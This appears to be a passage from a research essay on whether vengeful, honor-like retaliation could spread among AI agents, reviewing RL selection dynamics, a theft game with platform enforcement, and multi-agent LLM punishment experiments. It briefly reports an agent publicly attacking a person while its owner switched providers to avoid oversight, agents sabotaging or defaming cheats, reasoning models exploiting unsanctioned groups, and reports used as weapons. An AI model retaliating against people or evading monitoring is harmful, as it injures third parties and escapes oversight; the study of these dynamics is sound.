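Combativeness could spread faster among AI agents than among herders. An owner who believes that combative agents get better results can copy a personality file in seconds, whereas a boy needs years to learn to act like the most feared herder. But owners could also copy a file because it is funny or famous, so its spread would not show that it was useful.

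Developers replace or retrain a whole model at once. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models an agent's copies, or its successive versions, as a lineage in which people discard copies whose actions go unrewarded. All the copies face the same conditions at the same time, so the lineage ends if they all take the wrong action.

Selection can preserve behavior that is usually a mistake. Suppose that patience earns the reward in 90 percent of periods and retaliation earns it in the other 10 percent. Every rewarded copy leaves the same number of successors, and unrewarded copies leave none. A lineage that is always patient dies out the first time patience fails. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which 10 percent of the copies retaliate in each period. Real developers don't discard every copy of a model after one bad period and can usually correct it, so the pressure to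 keep some retaliation is likely to be much weaker than in this example.

### Reinforcement learning as natural selection

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and makes the behavior that earned high scores more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the change in a trait during such training follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

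Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω*Δ*s*]

*T* is the average level of the trait, *s* is how strongly a particular output shows it, and *ω* is the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of that output. The first term is therefore positive if training favors outputs that show the trait. The second term covers changes in how a given output scores on the trait, and is zero for traits that depend only on the output itself, such as whether the model retaliated.

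If a model retaliates 10 percent of the time when someone cheats it, a training step that makes retaliation 20 percent more likely raises the rate to 12 percent. If the model never retaliates, training has no retaliation to reinforce, so the rate stays at zero. But language models learn from human writing, which is full of revenge, so the starting rate is unlikely to be exactly zero.

A trait can also spread without earning any reward if it tends to appear alongside something that does. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from a user, and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half the hints in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests.

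Retaliation could spread this way too, for example if agents that persist after being refused finish more tasks. The result might look like a culture of honor, even though deterrence played no part in producing it. Better policing of theft wouldn't remove it, because theft didn't cause it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantitatively describing the training pressures that make a trait more common. The variety of the training tasks may be one of these pressures. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training makes a model more likely to seek reward deliberately. In the toy model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is diverse enough.

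If that is right, AI agents are less likely to develop a settled taste for revenge. An avenger does well only where others remember what it did, and a reward-seeking agent can retaliate there and ignore thefts elsewhere. Such an agent resembles the rational agents in Nowak and colleagues' simulation more than the honor agents. It also has the herder's original problem, because a thief can expect it to do nothing whenever revenge wouldn't benefit it.

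Whether training favors retaliation also depends on the length of the tasks. In the earlier example, a fight was worthwhile only if the herder expected more than six later encounters. If a training task ends before that many encounters, revenge lowers the agent's score and training makes it rarer. Much reinforcement learning uses self-contained math and coding problems, which have no later encounters. The reputation argument could apply only if an agent trained among others that remembered it.

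Developers can also measure and interfere with this process. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a behavior's frequency before reinforcement learning and its advantage under the reward to predict how it would spread. Predictions from a related equation for reward gains had a correlation of 0.79 with actual gains across 318 training runs. Beam's developers used such predictions to suppress unwanted habits, including unnecessary formatting.

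At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning aimed at beneficial traits improved behavior on dozens of benchmarks. The improvements extended beyond the domains used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure. A developer who noticed retaliation spreading would therefore have a reasonable chance of reducing it. It is less certain that the developer would want to, since customers may prefer an agent whose retaliation deters cheating.

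### The theft game with an authority

The earlier theft game included no authority. Suppose now that a platform reverses a victim's loss with probability *e*. The stolen property is still worth 10, an avenger still loses 6 by taking revenge, and thieves still recognize an avenger with probability *r* and leave him alone.

A forgiver's expected loss falls from 10 to 10(1 − *e*). An avenger whom the thief doesn't recognize loses the same amount plus 6, or 16 − 10*e*. A rare avenger therefore does better than a forgiver when:

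(1 − *r*)(16 − 10*e*) < 10(1 − *e*)

This simplifies to *r* > 6/(16 − 10*e*). With no enforcement the threshold is 0.375, as before. It rises to about 0.55 when the platform restores half of all losses and to about 0.86 when it restores nine-tenths. If it restores all losses, no amount of recognition gives an avenger an advantage.

The cost of revenge matters as much as the quality of enforcement. The costs in this table are only illustrations:

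| Cost to the avenger | Recognition needed at *e* = 0 | At *e* = 0.5 | At *e* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, such as a lost sale | above 0.09 | above 0.17 | above 0.50 |
| 6, as in the original game | above 0.375 | above 0.55 | above 0.86 |
| 20, such as a lawsuit or a closed account | above 0.67 | above 0.80 | above 0.95 |

Retaliation can spread even under fairly good enforcement if the retaliator loses little by it, but it also has to hurt the thief enough to deter him. If the platform takes from the thief whatever it restores to the victim, a thief expects to keep 10(1 − *e*), and retaliation must make him lose more than that. One agent's refusal to trade will seldom be enough, although a blacklist shared by many agents might be.

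The formula applies to an avenger who strikes back whether or not the platform restores the loss. A more patient avenger would strike only if the platform failed to restore it. Enforcement then reduces an avenger's losses and a forgiver's losses in the same proportion, so the threshold stays at 0.375 for any platform that isn't perfect. But the patient avenger's advantage shrinks as enforcement improves. If *r* is 0.6, the patient avenger loses 3.6 less than a forgiver when there is no enforcement, but only 0.36 less when *e* is 0.9, so selection for retaliation would continue much more slowly.

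Who compensates the victim also matters. If the platform uses its own funds and lets thieves keep the money, a thief has less to fear from a patient avenger, who usually gets his money back and doesn't retaliate. Once *e* passes 0.6, robbing a patient avenger is profitable even for a thief who recognizes him.

The formula also assumes that the platform punishes nobody. If the platform takes back the stolen 10 and fines the thief another 10, theft stops being profitable once *e* exceeds one-half, and avengers lose their advantage because nobody steals from forgivers either. The 2016 simulation has the same cutoff only by coincidence, since the cutoff here depends entirely on the size of the fine.

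Platforms may punish avengers too. If *e* is 0.5 and the platform imposes a penalty of 20 on half of them, the expected loss from taking revenge rises from 6 to 16, and the recognition needed rises from 0.55 to 0.76.

### How agents are deployed in 2026

Agents handle things worth taking, although nearly all of them belong to the agents' owners. How easily a victim can recover a loss depends on what was taken. A customer can dispute a card payment but usually can't reverse a cryptocurrency transfer. A stolen password or an unpaid day of work is even harder to recover, because the thief has already used it.

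Enforcement varies just as much. A company that runs a marketplace for agents can check its logs, reverse a payment and suspend the account that took it. Strangers on the open internet may have no one who can do all three. MJ Rathbun's owner switched between models from several providers, so that no company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent's account was still active days after the attack, and Shambaugh had no way to trace the owner.

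Courts can hold the owners of AI agents responsible for what the agents do, if the owners can be identified. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information its website's chatbot gave a traveler, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. This kind of liability discourages retaliation as well as cheating. An owner whose agent sabotages a cheat's servers or publishes lies about the cheat could be in more legal trouble than the cheat, while an owner whose agent just stops trading with the cheat faces little legal risk.

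The premise that agents learn is only partly true. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that use feedback from the world to adapt how they act, and notes that more of this learning now happens while the model is in use. But *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) explains that telling a model a new fact doesn't change the model. The fact helps in the current session but is lost afterward unless the agent has long-term memory. So if an agent steals and its victim retaliates, other copies of the thief learn nothing from the experience unless they share a record of it or a developer trains them on it.

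Thieves could find it much easier or much harder to tell which AI agents will retaliate than to tell which herders will. Copies of a model are much alike, so a thief who knows which model runs an agent could test his own copy thousands of times to see whether it retaliates, which a cattle thief could not do with a herder. However, the owner's instructions can change how a model behaves, and an agent can lie about which model it uses. Friedman and Singh raised a similar doubt about whether a stranger's show of temper can be trusted.

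The argument's biggest weakness is that it needs poor enforcement and good recognition in the same place. Greek shepherds had both. Among software agents, the verified accounts and activity logs that help thieves recognize avengers also help a platform find the thieves. Where nobody keeps such records, an agent can rob another without consequences, but the victim can't easily build a reputation for revenge.

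Cryptocurrency markets may be an exception. Many keep a public, permanent record of what each address has done, and usually nobody can reverse a payment. If many agents traded there and kept the same addresses for years, conditions would be fairly close to those in the Greek mountains.

### Alternatives to revenge

Even in such a market, a thief can open a new address and abandon the old one. A blacklist then stops working, and an avenger may have nobody to strike. Under the payoffs of the original theft game, the threat of revenge deters theft only if avengers catch more than 40 percent of thieves. Requiring a deposit to open an account would make identities harder to abandon, but whoever holds the deposit could use it to repay victims, which would make revenge less useful.

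Owners can also switch off an agent that becomes too much of a burden. This constrains agents only if owners pay attention, and MJ Rathbun's owner left it running for most of a week after a public attack.

An owner may also prefer to leave retaliation to other people's agents. In Friedman and Singh's model, clans had to penalize members who left it to others. A developer could avoid the problem by training every copy of a model to retaliate, but only if users couldn't change this behavior. Otherwise, a user could tell their own copy to let thefts pass, saving the money retaliation would cost while still benefiting from the model's reputation for it. Users might object to this restriction when they saw how much they were paying for retaliation.

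Escrow removes much of the need for deterrence. A third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers, so neither can take what the other has put in. If escrow reduces the amount at risk from 10 to 2, the recognition an avenger needs rises from 0.375 to 0.75, even if no authority restores losses. Escrow works best when delivery is easy to check. It is less helpful when a buyer claims that a report is badly written, and it doesn't protect passwords or reputations.

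Exclusion may be the most important alternative to retaliation, because agents can refuse to work with a cheat without using resources to harm it. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) tested this with 12 agents that repeatedly chose how much to contribute to a shared fund. Agents rated each other, and poor ratings made an agent less likely to join future groups. Agents that contributed less than their partners got worse ratings, but the system corrected their behavior only slightly and completely excluded fewer than 1 percent of agents. Discussion within groups affected contributions much more. The agents used small, older models, so newer ones may respond differently. Exclusion can still protect potential victims without reforming the cheat, as long as they can recognize the cheat when it comes back.

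## What experiments with populations of AI agents show

With AI agents, an experimenter can run the same population many times, with and without police, and count who hits back. Nobody can do that with herders. But an agent may hit back only because its instructions require it, or because hitting back earns more points. Five marks would separate an honor-like disposition from these simpler explanations:

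1. Retaliation is costly. The agent gives something up to strike back and gets nothing for it at the time.
2. It continues when it can no longer pay, for example in the last round of a game.
3. Slights trigger it as well as losses.
4. It spreads through the population as enforcement weakens.
5. It lasts for a while after enforcement returns.

AI agents may retaliate because experimenters instructed them to in the prompt, the text that gives an agent its role and task. They may also retaliate because the model learned to in training. Or retaliation can spread during the experiment because agents that retaliate leave more copies. Only this spread by selection tests the argument that weak enforcement favors retaliation.

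### Before 2025

In 2020 Raphael Köster and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents that gathered berries in a simple video-game world. Eating a forbidden berry marked an agent, and others could then zap it. The agents learned to punish, and they learned it better when the rules also banned a harmless berry, because this "silly rule" gave them more practice. But the experimenters rewarded agents for zapping a marked offender, so punishers gained points instead of losing them.

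*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) adapts a game from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Seven GPT-4 agents each took a test worth about 50 points or cheated for about 30 more. They then saw everyone's scores and discussed them, and any agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. The prompt set each agent's boldness and vengefulness on a scale from 1 to 7. Agents punished most when both were high, which mainly shows that GPT-4 follows such instructions.

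The prompt did not specify whom to side with, though. In two of the ten games among bold and vengeful agents, an honest agent punished a cheat, and another cheat then punished the honest agent. In two other games, almost everyone had cheated, and the agents punished whoever punished cheating. In Friedman and Singh's model, by contrast, a clan penalizes members who fail to take revenge.

Horiguchi and colleagues then added selection over 40 generations. The two highest scorers left two copies each, the middle three left one each, and the bottom two left none. In each generation, one agent got a random new level of boldness or vengefulness. Average vengefulness fluctuated around the middle of the scale, and punishment rose before settling down. This is weak evidence that selection favored moderate vengefulness, because the random changes alone would pull the average of such a small population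 toward the middle.

Selection by rank, as in a tournament that keeps its top scorers, can also reward spite, even if the punishment never deters anyone. Suppose an honest agent has 50 points and a cheat has 80. If the honest agent punishes the cheat, its own score falls to 30 and the cheat's falls to −10. The punisher has lost points but overtaken a rival, which may be enough to survive.

In GovSim, another experiment from 2024, five agents shared a fishery or a similar resource with no punishment and no authority over them. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that weaker models exhausted the resource within a few rounds, while only the most capable ones sustained it.

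### Retaliation in the instructions

Some later simulations leave even less for the model to decide. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) simulates hunters who can rob or fight each other. Robbing transfers energy from the victim to the robber, while fighting does twice as much damage but gains the attacker nothing. The prompt instructs a hunter who has waited three time steps to start planning retaliation, with blanks to fill in for the method and the goal. Without that instruction, the number of fights would be a good measure of revenge taken for no material gain, but with it, the number mostly measures how well the model follows instructions.

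*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) also used prompts to assign strategies to populations of eight agents, and tracked which strategies spread. When the model set the size of punishments, defectors took over by the second iteration, apparently because the punishments were too mild to deter anyone. When the experimenters set large punishments, the agents switched to cooperative strategies.

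### How often models hit back without being told to

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most had 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. They told the models only to maximize their scores. Two cooperators got 3 points each, and two defectors got 1 each. If only one player defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round.

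The table shows how often two of the models defected in the round after a partner cheated them, and in the round after they cheated a cooperative partner.

| Tournament | GPT-4o-mini, after being cheated | GPT-4o-mini, after cheating | Gemini 2.5 Flash, after being cheated | Gemini 2.5 Flash, after cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending | 85% | 67% | 97% | 80% |
| 25% chance of ending | 82% | 44% | 98% | 87% |
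| 10% chance, random players added | 77% | 55% | 89% | 81% |
| 10% chance, mostly AI players | 53% | 68% | 91% | 84% |

Both models defected only about 1 or 2 percent of the time after a round of mutual cooperation, so being cheated changed their behavior. But they also usually defected again after cheating a cooperative partner, when they had nothing to avenge. Claude 3 Haiku, which played only in the last tournament, defected 37 percent of the time after being cheated and 35 percent after cheating. Much of this apparent retaliation may just be a tendency not to resume cooperation after either player defects.

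Whatever the other player does, a player also earns at least one point more in that round by defecting than by cooperating. Revenge therefore hurts the player who takes it only if it ruins a partnership that would otherwise have recovered, whereas an avenger in the theft game loses 6 by fighting.

The same problem affects a tournament in which matches had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round. GPT-4o-mini never defected first, but it retaliated five of the six times that an opponent cheated it. Defecting scored higher than cooperating even in a final round, so self-interest could explain the retaliation, although it looks like revenge for its own sake when so few rounds were likely to remain.

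Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had groups of four agents play ten rounds of a public goods game, with every agent in a group running the same version of the open model Qwen 2.5. In each round, an agent divided 20 tokens between itself and a shared pot, and every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each member. An agent could then punish another member by paying one token to take three from them.

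In human groups, free riders who have been punished sometimes strike back at cooperators. Teo tested for this among the agents by comparing the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it gave in the next. The correlation was close to zero, ranging from −0.13 to 0.12 across six model sizes. Models of some sizes punished the most generous members hardest, and two of these sizes did so in the first round, before anyone could have had a grievance. The option to punish raises final contributions in human groups by about 12 tokens, but among the agents it lowered them slightly.

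At face value, the results suggest that training gave these models almost no tendency toward costly retaliation, but the agents may not have known that they had something to avenge. The published prompt for the punishment decision lists only what each member contributed in that round, not any punishment the agent had received earlier. The agents also never learned who had punished them. Separately, Teo's program counted any answer it couldn't read as no punishment. Teo expects this to have little effect on the correlation, but false zeros usually push a correlation toward zero.

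### When successful agents multiply

Payne and Alloui-Cros also let successful players multiply over five phases. The least forgiving strategy was Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the match. In one tournament where matches had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, it grew from two players to five. Under the same rules but against newer language models, among other opponents, it stayed at two. When the chance of ending was 75 percent, it died out, as did tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Gemini, which had switched to defecting almost every time, made up 16 of the 24 players at the end.

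This fits the theft game, where selection favored cheats over avengers when there weren't enough later encounters. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so a gain of two or three players may be luck. Players also couldn't earn a reputation for retaliating, because they saw only their history with their current opponent.

In the tournament with mostly AI players, a model's success did not depend simply on how much it retaliated. Each model started with four players. Gemini, the most punitive, finished with six. Claude, the most forgiving, finished with five, and GPT-4o-mini finished with three.

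*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) had models write whole strategies, which the researchers turned into programs and entered in matches of 1,000 rounds. The prompt told each model to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral, so selection acted on attitudes the researchers had supplied. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which repeats the procedure with newer models, the original study found a bias toward cooperation in ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

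In some matches, each move had a 10 percent chance of flipping by accident. Between two tit-for-tat players, one accidental defection can start something like a feud, with a long exchange of deliberate defections. Over a long match they spend equal time in all four possible outcomes, so with Payne and Alloui-Cros's payoffs each would average 2.25 points a round instead of the 3 they would get if both always cooperated. A population of quick retaliators would therefore do badly wherever agents often make mistakes.

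*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies games in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. The code reveals whether a program will retaliate, so bluffing is impossible, as with perfect recognition in the theft game. The researchers calculated how three types of Kimi-K2 agent with different objectives would spread if more successful types were copied more often. In one game, the type that maximized its own payoff did best. Because the comparison was between objectives, it doesn't show how much retaliation contributed.

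*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) comes closer to the herders' situation, because each agent, on its turn to give, sees what the recipient did in earlier rounds before deciding how much to donate. The richer half of the population survives each generation, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. In one version, a donor can also spend some of its resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's.

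In the published version, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) report that societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents used costly punishment to reach higher average scores, while societies of Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o agents did not benefit from it. Results also varied between runs of the same model. This is good evidence that costly punishment can help a group of language-model agents. It is weaker evidence about honor, because a donor who punishes a stingy recipient is usually responding to a wrong done to someone else. A higher group average also doesn't show that punishers did better than agents who left punishment to others.

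### Rules that a search discovered

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) applied selection to the rules of a whole group. A program started with no rules, had the model GPT-OSS-120B write and revise them over 30 iterations, and favored versions under which a group of six agents scored high. In a public goods game, the winning rules required agents to contribute all ten of their tokens every round and to spend one token punishing someone who had contributed less. In a grid world where agents gathered resources, the winning rules banned attacks and theft unless another agent had attacked first in the same turn.

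No one had written these rules into the agents' original prompts, so this looks like selection producing retaliation. But the search had some guidance, because the instructions for evaluating candidate rules mentioned resistance to free riding and included a question about whether the punishment was strategic.

The agents also seem to have hardly used their power to punish. The group's score is half its productivity, plus 0.3 times the share of agents that survive, minus 0.2 times the share of tokens spent on punishment. In the public goods game, productivity was 0.744 and at most a third of the agents could survive, so the score could not exceed 0.472 even with no punishment. The actual score was 0.472, so the agents must have spent almost no tokens on punishment. They probably contributed because the rules included an instruction to do so.

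Niranjani and colleagues describe the grid-world rule as deterrence through a credible threat. But the rule also told every agent not to attack first, which could by itself explain why conflict fell to zero. An experiment in which only some agents followed the rule could show whether the threat of retaliation protected them.

In 30 other runs, the agents proposed their own rules and voted on them every ten turns. They proposed a 5 percent penalty for low contributions, but never proposed that members pay to punish each other. The penalty resembles external enforcement, such as a court fine, more than revenge.

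The rules found by search also stopped helping when Niranjani and colleagues cut the return on contributions so far that giving to the shared pool destroyed value. Groups with the old rules then scored 0.477, compared with 0.513 for groups without any rules and 0.536 for groups that wrote their own. This resembles the persistence of southern honor only superficially, since the experimenters kept the old rules in place and the agents could not change them.

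### Adding and removing enforcement

The herding argument's most distinctive prediction is that weaker policing should produce more retaliation. In 2025 David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose between a group that punished free riders and a group that did not. According to Yehia and colleagues, GPT-4o agents joined the group with sanctions and cooperated, while models trained to reason at length before answering preferred the group without sanctions and exploited it. Weak enforcement attracted free riders in this experiment, but it is unclear whether any agents would have become vengeful in response.

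Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, studied agents that shared a renewable resource and could punish each other at a loss to themselves. In a first version with ten simple rule-following agents, they switched off punishment after 15 steps. Cooperation collapsed faster and the resource ran out sooner. But this removed the agents' own power to retaliate, whereas the honor theory is about what happens when an outside authority disappears and that power remains.

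Gupta and colleagues then replaced the simple agents with seven language models, in runs of up to 50 rounds. They mainly measured how long a society survived and how efficiently it harvested, neither of which shows how often agents punished each other. Societies where agents learned from successful neighbors but didn't vote on a shared rule lasted 17.6 rounds on average, hardly longer than the 16.2 rounds of societies where they did neither. Societies where agents only voted on a shared rule lasted 27.1 rounds.

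Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents copied short-term winners. If so, honor would spread poorly by imitation among them, because revenge harms the avenger at once and any benefit comes later. By contrast, a herder's neighbors may watch him for years before deciding whether to imitate him.

Yehia and colleagues placed police officers along an escape route from a burning café in a simulated town. Agents running on GPT-4o broke traffic rules 5 percent of the time within three tiles of an officer and 65 percent of the time more than twelve tiles away. The next day, agents walking through the same intersection broke the rules only 4 to 9 percent of the time, whether or not the experiment had included officers. The results show no lasting deterrent effect, although the paper's review of earlier research refers to one.

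The second day is a poor test of lost enforcement because the fire had also gone out, so the agents no longer had much reason to break the rules. The experiment also tested obedience to traffic law, and no agent had a wrong to avenge. A closer test of the theory would let agents steal from each other, withdraw the officers for several generations, and then bring them back.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), by Ye and Steinhardt, studies enforcement that relies on agents to report each other. The agents compete for a limited total reward. In the simplest version, the system removes any agent that someone reports, and the removed agent earns nothing afterward. An agent can therefore benefit from reporting a rival whether or not the rival did anything wrong, which makes reporting a potential weapon as well as a way to enforce rules. Ye and Steinhardt also study more robust versions.

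*CoopEval*, a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation, suggests that capable agents cooperate more with outside help. Recent models consistently defected when they played a social dilemma only once. The researchers tried repeated play, reputation systems, mediators to whom agents could delegate their decisions, and contracts that made payments depend on what each side did. Contracts and mediators worked better than repeated play and reputation, the two conditions on which an honor culture depends.

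### What agents think others expect

Honor depends partly on what a man thinks others will think of him, which behavior alone can't show. Muralidharan and colleagues therefore asked their 12 agents privately, after each of 20 rounds, how much members typically contributed to the shared fund and how much they ought to contribute.

The agents came to agree on both the typical and the proper contribution, but more closely on the typical one. When they could discuss their decisions, the standard deviation of their answers fell from 0.85 tokens to 0.10 for typical contributions and from 1.01 to 0.32 for proper ones. An agent that had contributed less than it thought proper tended to contribute more in the next round. Asking the agents these questions raised average contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of a possible 10, depending on the model.

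Muralidharan and colleagues then replaced four agents with newcomers who thought the proper contribution was half what the group thought it was. When the group had played 20 rounds before the change, the difference between the newcomers and the rest almost disappeared within five rounds, but when it had played only 10, some of the difference remained. So a norm can survive a change of membership among these agents, at least for a few rounds, and an older norm seems to survive better.

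This experiment had no costly punishment, so it measured a norm of generosity. But researchers could use similar questions to compare what agents think of revenge with what they expect others to think of it, and so test for the pluralistic ignorance that Vandello and colleagues found among southern men.

### The experiments and the five marks

The table compares the main experiments with language models. A dash means that the experiment did not test for that mark.

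| Study | Source of the punishment | Costly | Continues when it cannot pay | Answers slights | Spreads as enforcement weakens | Lasts after enforcement returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horiguchi and colleagues | Prompt, then selection | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Training, then selection | Not at the time | Unclear, since defecting always pays at once | – | – | – |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Training, then selection | Yes | – | – | – | – |
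| Teo | Training | Yes, but almost no retaliation | – | – | – | – |
| Niranjani and colleagues | Selection of group rules | Yes, but hardly used | Only because the rules were fixed | – | – | – |
| Gupta and colleagues | Training | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Yehia and colleagues | No retaliation | – | – | – | – | – |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | Poor ratings and exclusion | No | – | – | – | – |
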